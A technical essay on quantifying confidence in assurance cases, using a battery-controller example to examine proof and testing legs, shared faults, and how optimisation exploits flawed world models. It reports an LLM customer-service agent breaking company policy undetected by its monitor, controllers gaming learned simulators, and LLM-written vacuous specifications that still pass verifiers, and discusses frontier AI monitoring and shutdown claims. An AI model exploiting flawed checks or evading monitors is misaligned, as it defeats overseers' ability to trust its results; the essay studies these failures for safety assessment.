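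Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the methods work in practice. They found one experiment, with 31 master's students, and one survey of 21 safety experts, and considered neither strong enough to justify relying on a method to approve a system. They propose three tests for a method: different people who assess the same argument should get similar answers, different but acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar answers, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents.

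### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method is immune to these counterexamples, mainly because it applies only to arguments that have already passed a logical review. No reviewer would accept a sideclaim with almost no confidence behind it, so nobody would go on to calculate confidence in the top claim. Even if someone did, multiplication would give a sensible answer. With 90% confidence in the subclaims and 85% in the list, confidence in the top claim is 76.5%. With 99.9% in the list, it is 89.9%. For the pessimistic case, Bloomfield and Rushby quote 0.01% confidence in the list instead of 0.1%, but with either figure the confidence in safety falls below 0.1%.

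This resolves the hazard-list example and also works for the battery controller. If the assessor's confidence in the world model fell to 0.1%, confidence in the top claim would be about 0.1%. Graydon and Holloway recommend trying extreme inputs like this on any new method, and an assessor can do so in a minute on any developer's spreadsheet. If confidence in the model sideclaim is cut almost to zero and confidence in the top claim barely changes, the spreadsheet is wrong.

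The reply to masking is weaker. In a logical review, reviewers will catch a subclaim that is probably false, but they may miss one that is probably true and still too doubtful. Suppose 19 hazards each have 99% confidence and one has 80%. A reviewer might well accept all 20 subclaims, and their average is 98%, although the claim that engineers have dealt with every hazard is at most 80% probable. Bloomfield and Rushby say that reviewers will notice the weak subclaim from the numbers, but this happens only if someone looks at each number as well as the overall figure.

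Bloomfield and Rushby also consider what happens when a developer divides a subclaim. Two equally weighted subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the first into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would give less confidence than the whole. That is true of test campaigns, but a developer can also divide a hazard into ten without weakening the evidence about each part. Their own rule provides a better answer, which is to have the ten parts share the weight of the original subclaim instead of each getting as much weight as the weak one. The average then stays at 72.5%.

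Bloomfield and Rushby defend their rules with probability theory and worked examples, not with trials in which assessors use them, so the demand for evidence remains unmet. Their claims are fairly modest, though. In the March 2026 version of their report, they still treat logical and critical review as the main test of a case, and recommend the numbers as an additional tool for weighing cost against confidence and checking the balance of an argument. An assessor can safely use the numbers to see that the world model contributes more than five times as much doubt as the checker and the installed system. The figure of 98% is less secure, and nobody should approve or reject the controller because the result was 98% rather than 97%.

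Engineers who work with assurance cases seem to share the doubts about numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber reported in 2025 that practitioners doubted that a nuanced assessment could be reduced to a number or that quantitative methods gave trustworthy results, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that simpler calculations in a supporting role will reassure these practitioners. Qualitative words also have problems. Bloomfield and Rushby write that differing interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. To illustrate the problems with numbers, they cite the *Challenger* disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

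*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents confidence in each part of an argument as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and carries all three up to the top claim. An assessor might assign the world model a belief of 0.92, a disbelief of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 0.07. The doubt then comes mostly from missing evidence and hardly at all from signs of a fault, a distinction that a single doubt of 0.08 would hide. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods suit the assessment of evidence but not the logical steps above it. They think assessors should deal with disbelief by searching for defeaters before they calculate anything. To use the total-risk formula, the assessor would still have to convert the three numbers into a value or range for d, here from 0.01 to 0.08.

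### Safety cases for frontier AI

The battery controller has a proof at the centre of its case. Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI systems usually have to rest on tests, monitoring and judgement, which makes high confidence harder to reach. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. One of its claims was that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This had three subclaims:

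1. Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day (48% confidence).
2. The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection (81%).
3. The developer takes the system offline within a day of the main safety claim becoming false (56%).

The product is about 22%. The sum-of-doubts method gives zero because the three doubts add up to more than 1. Bloomfield and Rushby later pointed out that the subclaims form a conditional chain, since each step matters only if the previous ones succeed, so 22% is exact for these inputs. Such a low figure is still useful because it shows how much an improvement would help. If better monitoring raised the first subclaim to 90%, the product would nearly double, to about 41%, but it could never exceed 56%, the figure for the subclaim about taking the system offline.

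The same study found that a seven-component fragment of the case needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. It predicted that developers would find this very hard, especially when judging future events, and harder still for a complete case. The result assumes that every component is essential. Several diverse arguments for the same claim might give more confidence, as multiplying their doubts suggests.

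The study used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, but replaced the human experts with language models to make the inputs reproducible. Reproducibility alone is a weak reason to use a method because, as Graydon and Holloway remark, a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable without measuring anything.

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" but says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing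 frontier AI risk* set out sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

A case for the research stage would need a sideclaim much like the battery controller's. Tests of a sandbox show that it holds against the attempts the testers made. The developer would have to argue that these attempts adequately represent what the model in training might do, which is harder to believe the more capable that model is than the ones the testers used. Aviation and car makers can consult standards on how much assurance a given level of risk requires, but in 2025 no such standard existed for frontier AI.

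### From confidence to risk

The battery case ends with 98% confidence in its top claim. The assessor still needs the probability of a blackout, which none of the combination rules gives. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* expresses the chance that a deployed system is safe as a function of the probability stated in the claim and the confidence in the argument, but does not specify the function. The total-risk formula is one such function, but it also requires a value for h.

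Comparing two cases without h can make the more dangerous system look safer. Suppose a second controller has a less thoroughly tested world model, so the assessor is only 95% confident in the same top claim. But its hardware limits how much power it can switch at once, which reduces h from 0.05 to 0.005. Its total risk is about 0.00025 per year, a quarter of the first controller's. A regulator who required only 98% confidence would still reject this controller and approve the first.

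The developer can avoid this by adding h to the case as a separate claim that, if the world model is inadequate, the controller causes a wide-area blackout with probability at most 0.05 per year. That claim needs evidence, such as the record of near misses on similar grids, and a sideclaim that the evidence does not depend on the same world model.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow a developer to leave a concern unresolved only after showing that the chance of having judged it wrongly, combined with its worst consequences, is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is the regulator's tolerance of one blackout in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 per year, and the assessor uses h to measure the consequences. The doubt about the checker and the installed system contributes 0.002 × 0.05, or 0.0001, which is exactly the limit. The specification contributes 0.00035 and the world model 0.00055, each over the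 limit by itself, so the developer must reduce both doubts, or reduce h, before the case is complete.

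## Adding testing as a second line of argument

Testing the battery controller can reduce the risk it poses, and the results can serve as a second argument for the same claim. If the proof is worthless because the world model is wrong, the tests may still expose a dangerous controller. How likely they are to do so depends mostly on what they have in common with the proof.

A case built this way is a *multi-legged argument*, and each separate line of argument for the claim is an *argument leg*.

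### Belt and braces

Pairing proof with testing goes back to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), a standard for safety-related software in defence equipment. It suggested using one argument from logical proof and another from statistical testing, in which engineers run the system on situations drawn at random from those it will meet in service. According to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, this was the first standard to explicitly require a safety case for software. The standard became obsolete in 2005. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) recounts that engineers kept downloading it and the ministry eventually decided to bring it back.

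Other safety cases have used different pairs of arguments. The case for the shutdown software at Sizewell B combined an argument about the quality of the design process with one based on direct evaluation of the finished system. Some cases back up a long, complicated argument with a deliberately simple one. In others, two teams work from the same evidence without talking to each other.

*Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) was the first attempt at a theory of how much confidence the second leg adds. A later version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004), treats a leg as assumptions and evidence that together support a claim at a certain level of confidence. A leg can therefore be weak because its assumptions are doubtful or because it has too little evidence.

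More evidence of the same kind reduces only the doubt that would remain if its assumptions were true. Suppose a test campaign would leave a 1% doubt about a safety claim if its assumptions were true, and the assessor is 99% sure that they are. If the claim is false whenever the assumptions are false, the total doubt is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01, or about 2%. Ten times as many tests would bring the total close to 1%, but no number of tests would bring it below 1%.

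A proof leg has the opposite profile. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, a successful proof makes the claim certain if its assumptions are true, so all the doubt comes from the assumptions. With both legs, the claim can be false only if the proof's assumptions are false. This gives

doubt ≤ α × P(only the proof's assumptions are false) + P(both legs' assumptions are false)

where α is the doubt that the tests leave when their own assumptions are true. If α is 0.1 and each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false, testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.19 and the proof alone leaves 0.10. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the combined doubt is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.019. That equals 0.19 × 0.10, the answer that the product-of-doubts rule would give.

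Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is implausible. If engineers discovered that their tests did not represent real use, they would have reason to suspect they had misunderstood the system in other ways too, including in the proof's specification. Suppose that when the proof's assumptions are false, the tests' assumptions are also false half the time. The combined doubt is then 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.055, nearly three times the figure if the two were independent. If the two sets of assumptions always fail together, the doubt is 0.10, the same as with the proof alone.

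### Littlewood and Wright's network

Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out the same example in more detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They used a Bayesian network with six quantities to assess the claim that a safety system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.001.

| Quantity | Possible values | Counterpart for the battery controller |
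|---|---|---|
| True probability of failure on demand | Anything from 0 to 1 | The real chance that the controller causes a blackout |
| Specification | Correct or incorrect | The world model and the specification |
| Verification result | Verified or not | The certificate |
| Test oracle | Correct or incorrect | Whatever decides whether a test ended safely |
| Test result | No failures or some failures | The record of the test campaign |
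| Acceptance | Accepted or rejected | The assessor's decision |

In software testing, an *oracle* is the person, program or rule that judges whether the system responded correctly. If the oracle is wrong, the system can fail a test without anyone noticing.

In the network, the true failure probability and the specification together determine how likely the system is to pass verification, while the true failure probability and the oracle determine how likely it is to pass the tests. Acceptance depends only on those two results. The specification is also linked to the oracle and to the true failure probability, because people who got the specification wrong are more likely to have misjudged what counts as a failure and to have built a worse system. A single misunderstanding can therefore undermine both the verification leg and the testing leg of the argument.

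Littlewood and Wright then assign probabilities to each link. Two of their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic:

- If the specification is incorrect, the system always passes verification, however dangerous it is.
- If the oracle is incorrect, the tests never reveal a failure.

Even if the specification is correct, verification can reject a perfect system or pass an imperfect one, with probabilities that depend on the assessor's beliefs. A correct test oracle detects every failure, so a system with failure probability *s* on each test passes all *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*.

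The assumption about an incorrect specification matters most for a model-relative proof. Littlewood and Wright do not discuss world models, so the battery example extends their work by replacing the incorrect specification with an inadequate world model. This extension seems fair because, if the world model is inadequate, a dangerous controller might have exactly the same certificate as a safe one.

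The assumption is probably too harsh in many cases. Some dangerous controllers would fail verification even against a faulty model. For example, a world model with the wrong battery settings could still show that a controller overloads the lines. But Littlewood and Wright also make an optimistic assumption in the network, that the tests perfectly represent real use, which they call unrealistic. So the results are better read as showing how the legs interact than as safe upper limits.

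### Why 4,602 tests

In the main examples, the system passes 4,602 tests without a failure. This number comes from a simpler problem, with a perfect oracle and no proof. Suppose an assessor begins with no idea of the failure probability and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* tests without a failure, the chance that the true value is above 0.001 is

0.999^(*n* + 1)

This falls to 1% when *n* is 4,602, so 4,602 clean tests give 99% confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood use 4,603, the number of tests that a system with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 would have a 1% chance of passing without a failure. The figures differ by one because the assessor's initial belief has the same effect as one extra clean test.

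The 99% figure depends on the oracle being correct. In the network, where the oracle may be wrong, the same 4,602 tests can leave several per cent doubt.

### When the specification and the oracle are wrong together

One of Littlewood and Wright's examples isolates this effect. The specification has a 20% chance of being incorrect, and verification is always accurate when the specification is correct. Half the systems with correct specifications are perfect, compared with a fifth of those with incorrect ones. About 37% of the imperfect systems have a failure probability above 0.001.

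Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 have correct specifications. Verification passes the 400 of these that are perfect and rejects the other 400. The remaining 200 systems have incorrect specifications, and all pass verification. They include 40 perfect systems and 160 imperfect ones. About 59 of the imperfect ones are worse than the claim allows, and the tests have to catch them.

If the oracle is also wrong in all 200 cases, the tests catch none of them. The assessor accepts 600 systems, 59 of them worse than claimed, so the doubt is 0.098. If the oracle is right in all 200 cases, the tests reject about 131 of the imperfect systems, including nearly all of the 59. The assessor then accepts 468 systems, of which on average about 0.1 is worse than claimed, so the doubt is 0.00022.

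The doubt differs by a factor of more than 400 between the two calculations, although both use the same proof, number of tests and chance of a wrong specification. Even a little overlap between errors in the specification and errors in the oracle removes most of the benefit. If the oracle is wrong in one in ten of the cases where the specification is wrong, the doubt is about 0.012, more than 50 times the lower figure.

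### How much the second leg adds

Littlewood and Wright also compare each leg alone with the two together, this time allowing verification to make mistakes:

| Example | Doubt from proof alone | Doubt from tests alone | Doubt from both | Product of the single doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs with complementary weaknesses | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Legs that tend to fail together | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.009 |

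In the first example, the second line of argument removes nearly two thirds of the doubt. In the second example, adding the proof to the tests removes only about a sixth. Simply multiplying the doubts from the two lines of argument would understate the remaining doubt by a factor of about three in the first example and seven in the second.

Littlewood and Wright say that in their first example the specification and the oracle tend to be right or wrong together, with a covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities they list give −0.075. The specification is wrong 35% of the time and the oracle 50%, so both would be wrong 17.5% of the time if the errors were independent. In the example, both are wrong only 10% of the time. The published doubts match the listed probabilities. With independent errors and everything else unchanged, the same formula would give a combined doubt of about 0.07. With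 a covariance of positive 0.075, it would give about 0.09, and the second leg would remove only about a quarter of the doubt. A developer who quotes the reduction from 0.12 to 0.045 is therefore assuming that the tests are more reliable than usual in the cases where the proof is unsound.

In the second example, the specification and the oracle are each wrong 20% of the time, and both are wrong 10% of the time instead of the 4% expected by chance. If these errors were independent, the combined doubt would fall from 0.062 to 0.032. That would still be more than three times the product, so shared errors cannot be the only reason multiplication fails.

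Both legs also start from the same initial opinion of the system. In the first example, the assessor's initial doubt is about 0.20. If neither leg contained any evidence, each would leave the doubt at 0.20, but multiplying them would give 0.04, because it counts the initial confidence of 80% twice. To avoid this, the assessor can use the tests to update the doubt that remains after the proof, asking how likely a dangerous system *that has already passed the proof* would be to pass the tests as well.

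All these figures come from beliefs that Littlewood and Wright invented by choosing values for up to 12 parameters. They say their results show only what might happen when real experts judge real systems. For some values, adding a successful proof to successful tests slightly lowers confidence; a later section discusses this effect.

### What to test against

Most tests of the battery controller also need a model. If the real grid has ten serious disturbances a year, the controller would need about 460 years to face 4,602 of them, so the developer will want to test it in a simulator. The cheapest simulator is the world model the engineers have already built.

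Tests in that simulator would add very little. If the batteries have a low-voltage cut-off that the world model omits, the simulated batteries will stay connected in every test, just as they do in the proof. A million runs without a failure would show that the controller behaves well in the model, which the proof already establishes for every case the model contains. Such tests can still find a mistake in the proof checker or in the installed software, but mistakes of these kinds account for only 0.002 of the 0.02 model doubt.

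So the developer should test against the real world or against a model that other people built separately. Real tests have no modelling error, but the developer can run only a few. If the developer stages 60 faults on the real grid and the controller handles them all correctly, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 5% on the chance that it mishandles such a fault. A separately built simulator can run thousands of tests, but it may repeat some of the world model's errors. A compromise is to connect real batteries and protective relays to a simulated grid, so that the least understood equipment is real and the rest is simulated.

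An experiment with an AI agent shows how easily one source of evidence can repeat another. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, applied several checking methods to 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer-service agent. The benchmark's oracle, which judged only the outcome, marked 231 runs as failures. Huang trained a monitor on the oracle's verdicts, and it raised an alarm on 161 of those 231 runs. The expected overlap would have been 93 if the monitor's alarms had been independent of the oracle's verdicts.

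The monitor had learned the oracle's blind spots along with its judgements, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. In 30 runs, the agent broke company policy by restoring a phone line after reading that the customer's contract had ended. The oracle scored 22 of these runs as successes, and the monitor caught none of the 30. When Huang instead trained the monitor on verdicts about that rule, it caught 22 of the 30.

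Huang also had a second program check the agent's compliance with 20 rules, and it agreed with the first program on every rule in every run. Both programs were written from the same written rules, so their agreement is good evidence that the code is right but no evidence that anyone interpreted the rules correctly. Rebuilding the grid simulator from the world model's design document would have the same limitation.

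For the most capable AI systems, supporting one safety claim with several diverse arguments is still largely an aspiration. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists this approach among its ideas for future research.

### Finding what the legs share

Shared assumptions can be hard to see because the claims they support look unrelated. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of programs that run on one computer. The claim that no program can take another's processor time is logically separate from the claim that no program can interfere with another's memory, but the same operating-system kernel may enforce both.

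To find such overlaps, the assessor can list everything each leg relies on and ask of each item, "If this were wrong, would a dangerous controller still pass?" An item that gets a yes for both legs is a shared weakness. For the battery controller, the search might find these:

| What both legs rely on | How a dangerous controller could pass both | How to separate the legs |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a blackout | Both ignore a cascade in the neighbouring region | The neighbouring operator writes the pass criteria for the tests |
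| The manufacturer's model of the batteries | Neither includes the low-voltage cut-off | Use real batteries in the tests |
| The same grid recordings | Engineers tuned both simulators to years without a deep voltage drop | Stage a voltage drop on part of the grid |
| The same engineers | A disturbance they forgot to model is also one they forget to test | An outside team chooses the disturbances |
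| The same software for importing grid data | A line with the wrong rating appears in both simulators | Import the data with a second program |

The assessor should record the result in the assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the method, gives the example of a system that has passed several statistical tests. It separates the fact that the system passed from the inference that the system is reliable, and attaches to that inference a sideclaim that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied. The battery case needs a further sideclaim, that the tests do not share the proof's faults. Without it, a reviewer may treat the proof and the tests as independent reasons for approval.

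### The battery controller with a testing leg

The assessor can now estimate how much the tests reduce the risk. Suppose the tests prevent nine in ten of the blackouts a fault would have caused if they do not share that fault with the proof, because the controller fails them and the assessor rejects it, but prevent none if they do share it. The estimate then has the same form as Bloomfield and Littlewood's bound, except that only the shared part of the doubt counts in full and the rest counts for a tenth.

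The doubts are still 0.011 for the world model, 0.007 for the specification and 0.002 for the checker and the installed system. The assessor judges that a separately built simulator would repeat a fifth of the world model's faults, since both teams would use some of the same manufacturers' data. If the pass criteria come straight from the specification, the tests share all of its faults. If a separate team writes them, the tests share 30%. The tests run the installed software, so they share none of the faults in the last group. With h at 0.05 for every kind of fault and no monitor, the results are:

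| Testing leg | Shared part of model doubt | Total risk per year (R) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0010 |
| Tests in the verified world model, judged by its specification | 0.018 | 0.00091 |
| Tests in a separate simulator, judged by the same specification | 0.0092 | 0.00051 |
| Tests in a separate simulator, with separate pass criteria | 0.0043 | 0.00029 |
| Tests that share no faults with the proof | 0 | 0.00010 |

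The last row shows the result of multiplying the doubts, and it is the only one close to the regulator's tolerance of one blackout in 10,000 years. The developer should not expect to reach that figure, because even two teams that share no data or staff have probably learned from the same textbooks and past blackouts, and grid engineers in general may not yet understand how large numbers of batteries behave together.

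Judging by the table, the testing budget is probably better spent on having a separate team write the pass criteria than on making the tests more thorough. If the tests in the third row prevented 99 in 100 of the blackouts from unshared faults, instead of 90 in 100, the risk would fall only from 0.00051 to 0.00047. A separate team would bring it down to 0.00029, probably for much less money.

A developer can go further and design the tests around the proof's known weaknesses, for example by concentrating on deep voltage drops and on the regional border. Bloomfield and Littlewood call this forced diversity, by analogy with backup systems that engineers deliberately build in different ways. They expect a leg that avoids the other's assumptions to need more evidence to reach the same confidence, because it has less to build on. They are also wary of forced diversity because designers of backup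 systems have often claimed more independence than they achieved. Forced diversity addresses only the weaknesses that somebody has already identified.

### If the controller fails a test

When the proof and the tests conflict, the tests take precedence. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, the proof supports a claim that the software has no faults of a certain kind, so a single test failure caused by such a fault refutes the claim. Only the tests then support the safety case, though they might still be enough for a weaker claim. One failure in more than 6,600 tests supports, with 99% confidence, a claim that the probability of failure is below 0.001.

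The battery controller's proof bounds the probability of a blackout at one in a million per year, so one simulated blackout does not strictly contradict it. With ten serious disturbances a year, that bound allows a blackout in at most about one disturbance in ten million. If the bound holds and the tests represent those disturbances fairly, the chance of seeing even one blackout in 4,602 tests is below 0.05%. The assessor should conclude that something is wrong with the proof's assumptions or with the test simulator, and withhold approval until the engineers find out which.

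If the engineers then change the controller, they need a new proof. They also cannot simply add the earlier clean tests to the new record, because those tests were of a different controller. If they change the world model instead, they should also look for other faults with the same cause. For example, a missing cut-off in one manufacturer's batteries is a reason to check the batteries of every other manufacturer.

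## When a successful proof should lower confidence in the model

When a proof attempt fails, engineers can change either the controller or the world model. Some changes to the model correct real mistakes, but others remove a hazard that was blocking the proof, sometimes without anyone noticing. A bound is easier to prove in a model with fewer hazards, so a successful proof can be evidence that the model leaves out a hazard.

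### A proof as evidence about the model

The assessor's 2% doubt about the basis of the battery controller's proof came from audits, recordings and tests on site. None of that evidence included the fact that the developer's search for a proof succeeded. Suppose such a search succeeds 30% of the time if the model is adequate and 90% of the time if it is not. Of 1,000 similar projects, 20 have inadequate models, and 18 of those end with a proof. The other 980 have adequate models, and 294 of those end with a proof. By Bayes' rule, the doubt after a successful search is

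(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) = 18 / 312 ≈ 0.058

The successful proof has nearly tripled the doubt about the model. With h at 0.05, the total risk rises from about 0.001 to about 0.0029 per year. If the search for a proof had failed, the doubt would have fallen to 2 in 688, or about 0.3%, because a model probably still includes the hazards when no proof can be found.

Only the ratio between the two success rates matters, so rates of 10% and 30% would give the same answer. There is some reason to expect a ratio above 1, because model doubt covers only faults that could break the bound, and most of those make the modelled grid safer than the real one. The developer can measure the ratio for a known hazard by deleting it from a copy of the model and running the same search on both. If the search succeeds for three of ten candidate controllers in the full model and nine of ten in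 the copy, the ratio for that kind of omission is about 3.

Lower confidence in the model usually comes with higher confidence in the controller. Suppose that if the model is adequate, the search succeeds exactly when the controller meets the bound. The assessor could be at most about 31% confident before the search that the controller meets the bound, but can be at least 94% confident after a successful search. A proof can reduce confidence in the safety claim only if the assessor already had good reasons to believe it.

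### Two counterexamples

Littlewood and Wright found cases like this in their network for combining verification with testing. The claim is again that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.001.

In the first case, which has no tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 99.97% to 77.1% after the system passes verification. The assessor believes that almost every system with a correct specification is good enough, but only about one in 700 is perfect. Verification against a correct specification rejects nearly all the imperfect systems and about 40% of the perfect ones.

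Of a million such systems, about 284 have incorrect specifications and, under the network's pessimistic assumption, all of them pass verification. Of the remaining 999,716, only about 955 pass. So 23% of the systems that pass have incorrect specifications, and the assessor expects those systems to fail on most demands. The danger from incorrect specifications was negligible before verification because they were so rare, but verification filtered out almost all the other systems.

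Littlewood and Wright suggest that this assumption exaggerates the effect, but that the effect could remain under a milder one. With their numbers, a successful verification would still raise the doubt about the claim roughly tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, even if only one in 100 systems with an incorrect specification passed.

The second case adds 10,006 tests without a failure:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Doubt about the specification |
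|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 | 0.03% |
| Verification only | 0.9659 | 3.9% |
| Tests only | 0.9996 | 0.04% |
| Verification and tests | 0.9671 | 3.7% |

The tests and the verification each raise confidence on their own, but adding the verification to the tests multiplies the doubt about the claim by almost 90. Littlewood and Wright's explanation is that a long run without failures slightly raises the suspicion that the test oracle is missing them, and an assessor who doubts the oracle also doubts the specification. This seems to explain only a small part of the increase, since the tests barely change the doubt about the specification in the table. Verification raises that doubt to nearly 4% with or without the tests. The doubt about the claim is then about 3%, which is much lower than the 20% an assessor started with but much higher than the 0.04% reached with tests alone.

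Clean tests can also lower confidence when there is no proof. In another example, 17,921 clean tests reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8% because a broken oracle becomes a plausible explanation for such a good record. But Littlewood and Wright found no case in which clean tests lowered confidence after a supportive verification.

They found these examples by numerical search, and they doubt that real experts hold such beliefs. In the second example, the assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct and thinks that many bad systems fail nearly every time. A new battery controller is unlikely to be such a case, because nobody has strong grounds for trusting it before the proof. A controller that had already passed an excellent series of tests before the proof would be closer to the examples.

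Claims of perfection behave better. A system that never fails will pass every test, whatever the state of the oracle, so

P(perfect | clean tests) = P(perfect) / P(clean tests)

which cannot be lower than P(perfect). Littlewood and Wright prove that this also holds when the tests follow a successful verification. They have no matching result for verification itself. In their network a perfect system can fail verification, much as a safe controller can defeat a search for a proof. If perfect systems rarely passed and systems with incorrect specifications always did, passing could still count against perfection.

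### Searching until something passes

Developers usually generate many controllers and try to verify the one that does best in the world model. This selection favours controllers that benefit from the model's errors.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this problem for decisions in general. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates each with an unbiased error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 1,000 options, the expected disappointment would be about 3.2. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, revised some of their figures but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. To correct for it, they propose adjusting the estimates with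 Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism".

Suppose the battery model omits the low-voltage cut-off. Of 1,000 candidate controllers, 990 keep the voltage well above the cut-off level, and ten let it sag because this gets more out of the batteries. In the model the sag is harmless, so those ten score best. A controller chosen at random has a 1% chance of depending on the omission, but the one the developer submits almost certainly depends on it.

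The search can therefore raise h as well as d. The assessor estimated h from near misses on grids whose operators had never tuned their decisions to this world model. If tuning raised h from 0.05 to 0.2, the total risk would be about 0.004 per year even if d stayed at 0.02.

#### Agents that exploit learned models

In a well-known experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *World Models*) trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the game.

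According to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), another account of the same work, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With almost no randomness in the imitation, the controller usually got the perfect score of 2,100. It then did worse in the real game than a player that moved at random, so the perfect score was a sign that something was wrong with the model. When the researchers added randomness to the imitation, the controller scored only 918 there but 1,092 in the real game.

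*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that it is very hard to rule out errors in how a model ranks policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. If the set of policies includes all the small variations on some policy, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from trivial cases and models that happen to rank all the policies correctly. The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions. It counts even tiny ranking errors, so by itself it does not show that the errors matter.

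A second theorem in the same paper limits their size. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next step, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. The model and reality cannot both favour opposite policies by more than ε if the planning horizon, in steps, is shorter than

√(ε / δ)

With a horizon of 100 steps, δ would have to be below one in a million to keep ε to 0.01. With 1,000 steps, δ would have to be a hundred times smaller. So a controller that plans a few minutes ahead is much less exposed to model errors than one that plans a whole day ahead.

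Robotics researchers now encounter this problem routinely. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to pick up a box. The policy exploited two errors in the robot's learned model. In the model, moving a hand into a lifting pose made the box jump into the robot's grasp, and the robot could also pull the box from a distance. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and retrained the model on recordings of what happened, which removed both errors.

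Data from the optimised policy seem to be much more useful than data from the original policy. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a learned video model. Success in the model kept rising, while success in the environment it imitated lagged behind. With 1,500 recordings from the original policy, the trained policy succeeded 75.8% of the time. Adding 1,000 more recordings from the original policy raised this only to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 from the partly trained policy instead raised it to 82.5%. One other technique was kept the same in all three cases.

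Researchers have become better at controlling these errors, though they still treat them as unavoidable. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained each stage of a long task separately so that prediction errors had less time to build up, and raised a real robot's success rate at packaging phones from 30% to 75%. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores each stretch of imagined experience for signs of hallucination. Some systems show little exploitation. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual performance stayed close when the task was swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

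These models are learned, but people write the battery controller's world model, and a proof has to hold across every case in it. This should remove the strangest errors, such as boxes that jump into a hand. But a proof gives no protection against a hazard missing from the model, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that controllers also exploit the differences between ordinary robot simulators and real physics.

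### Proofs that hold trivially

In the most extreme case, the specification rules out nothing, and engineers call the proof *vacuous*. For example, the battery controller's certificate requires every blackout state to score at least 1. If a typo means that no state counts as a blackout, a score of zero everywhere satisfies every condition, and the verifier certifies a blackout risk of zero for any controller.

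Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, looked for vacuous and otherwise faulty specifications. They had language models write specifications and proofs for 762 Rust programs, using the verifier Verus. Each specification has a precondition, which defines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output. If no input can satisfy the precondition, or every output satisfies the postcondition, any program passes.

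Wang and colleagues flagged only 104 of the 7,081 accepted specifications they examined as trivial in this way. Partial omissions were far more common. For example, one program had to return the shortest list in a collection. Its specification required a list of the right length but did not require the list to come from the collection. Nearly a quarter of the accepted specifications failed at least one concrete test, and only 42.3% passed every check. This last figure probably understates their quality, because one check marks down a new specification when an attempt to prove that it agrees with another one fails.

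A tool that gets more proofs accepted does not necessarily write better specifications. With the same language model, one tool got 77% of its attempts past the verifier and another got 73%. But about 13% of the first tool's specifications guaranteed nothing about the output, compared with 0.4% of the second's.

Overall, though, an accepted proof made it more likely that the specification was correct. Among attempts that reached the proof stage, Verus accepted about 93% of those whose specifications provably matched the reference and about 71% of the rest. The ratio in Bayes' rule was therefore below 1, the reverse of the battery example. This is probably because a language model that gets the specification wrong often gets the proof wrong too. The ratio should be higher for a skilled developer who keeps searching until something passes, because such a developer will rarely fail through incompetence.

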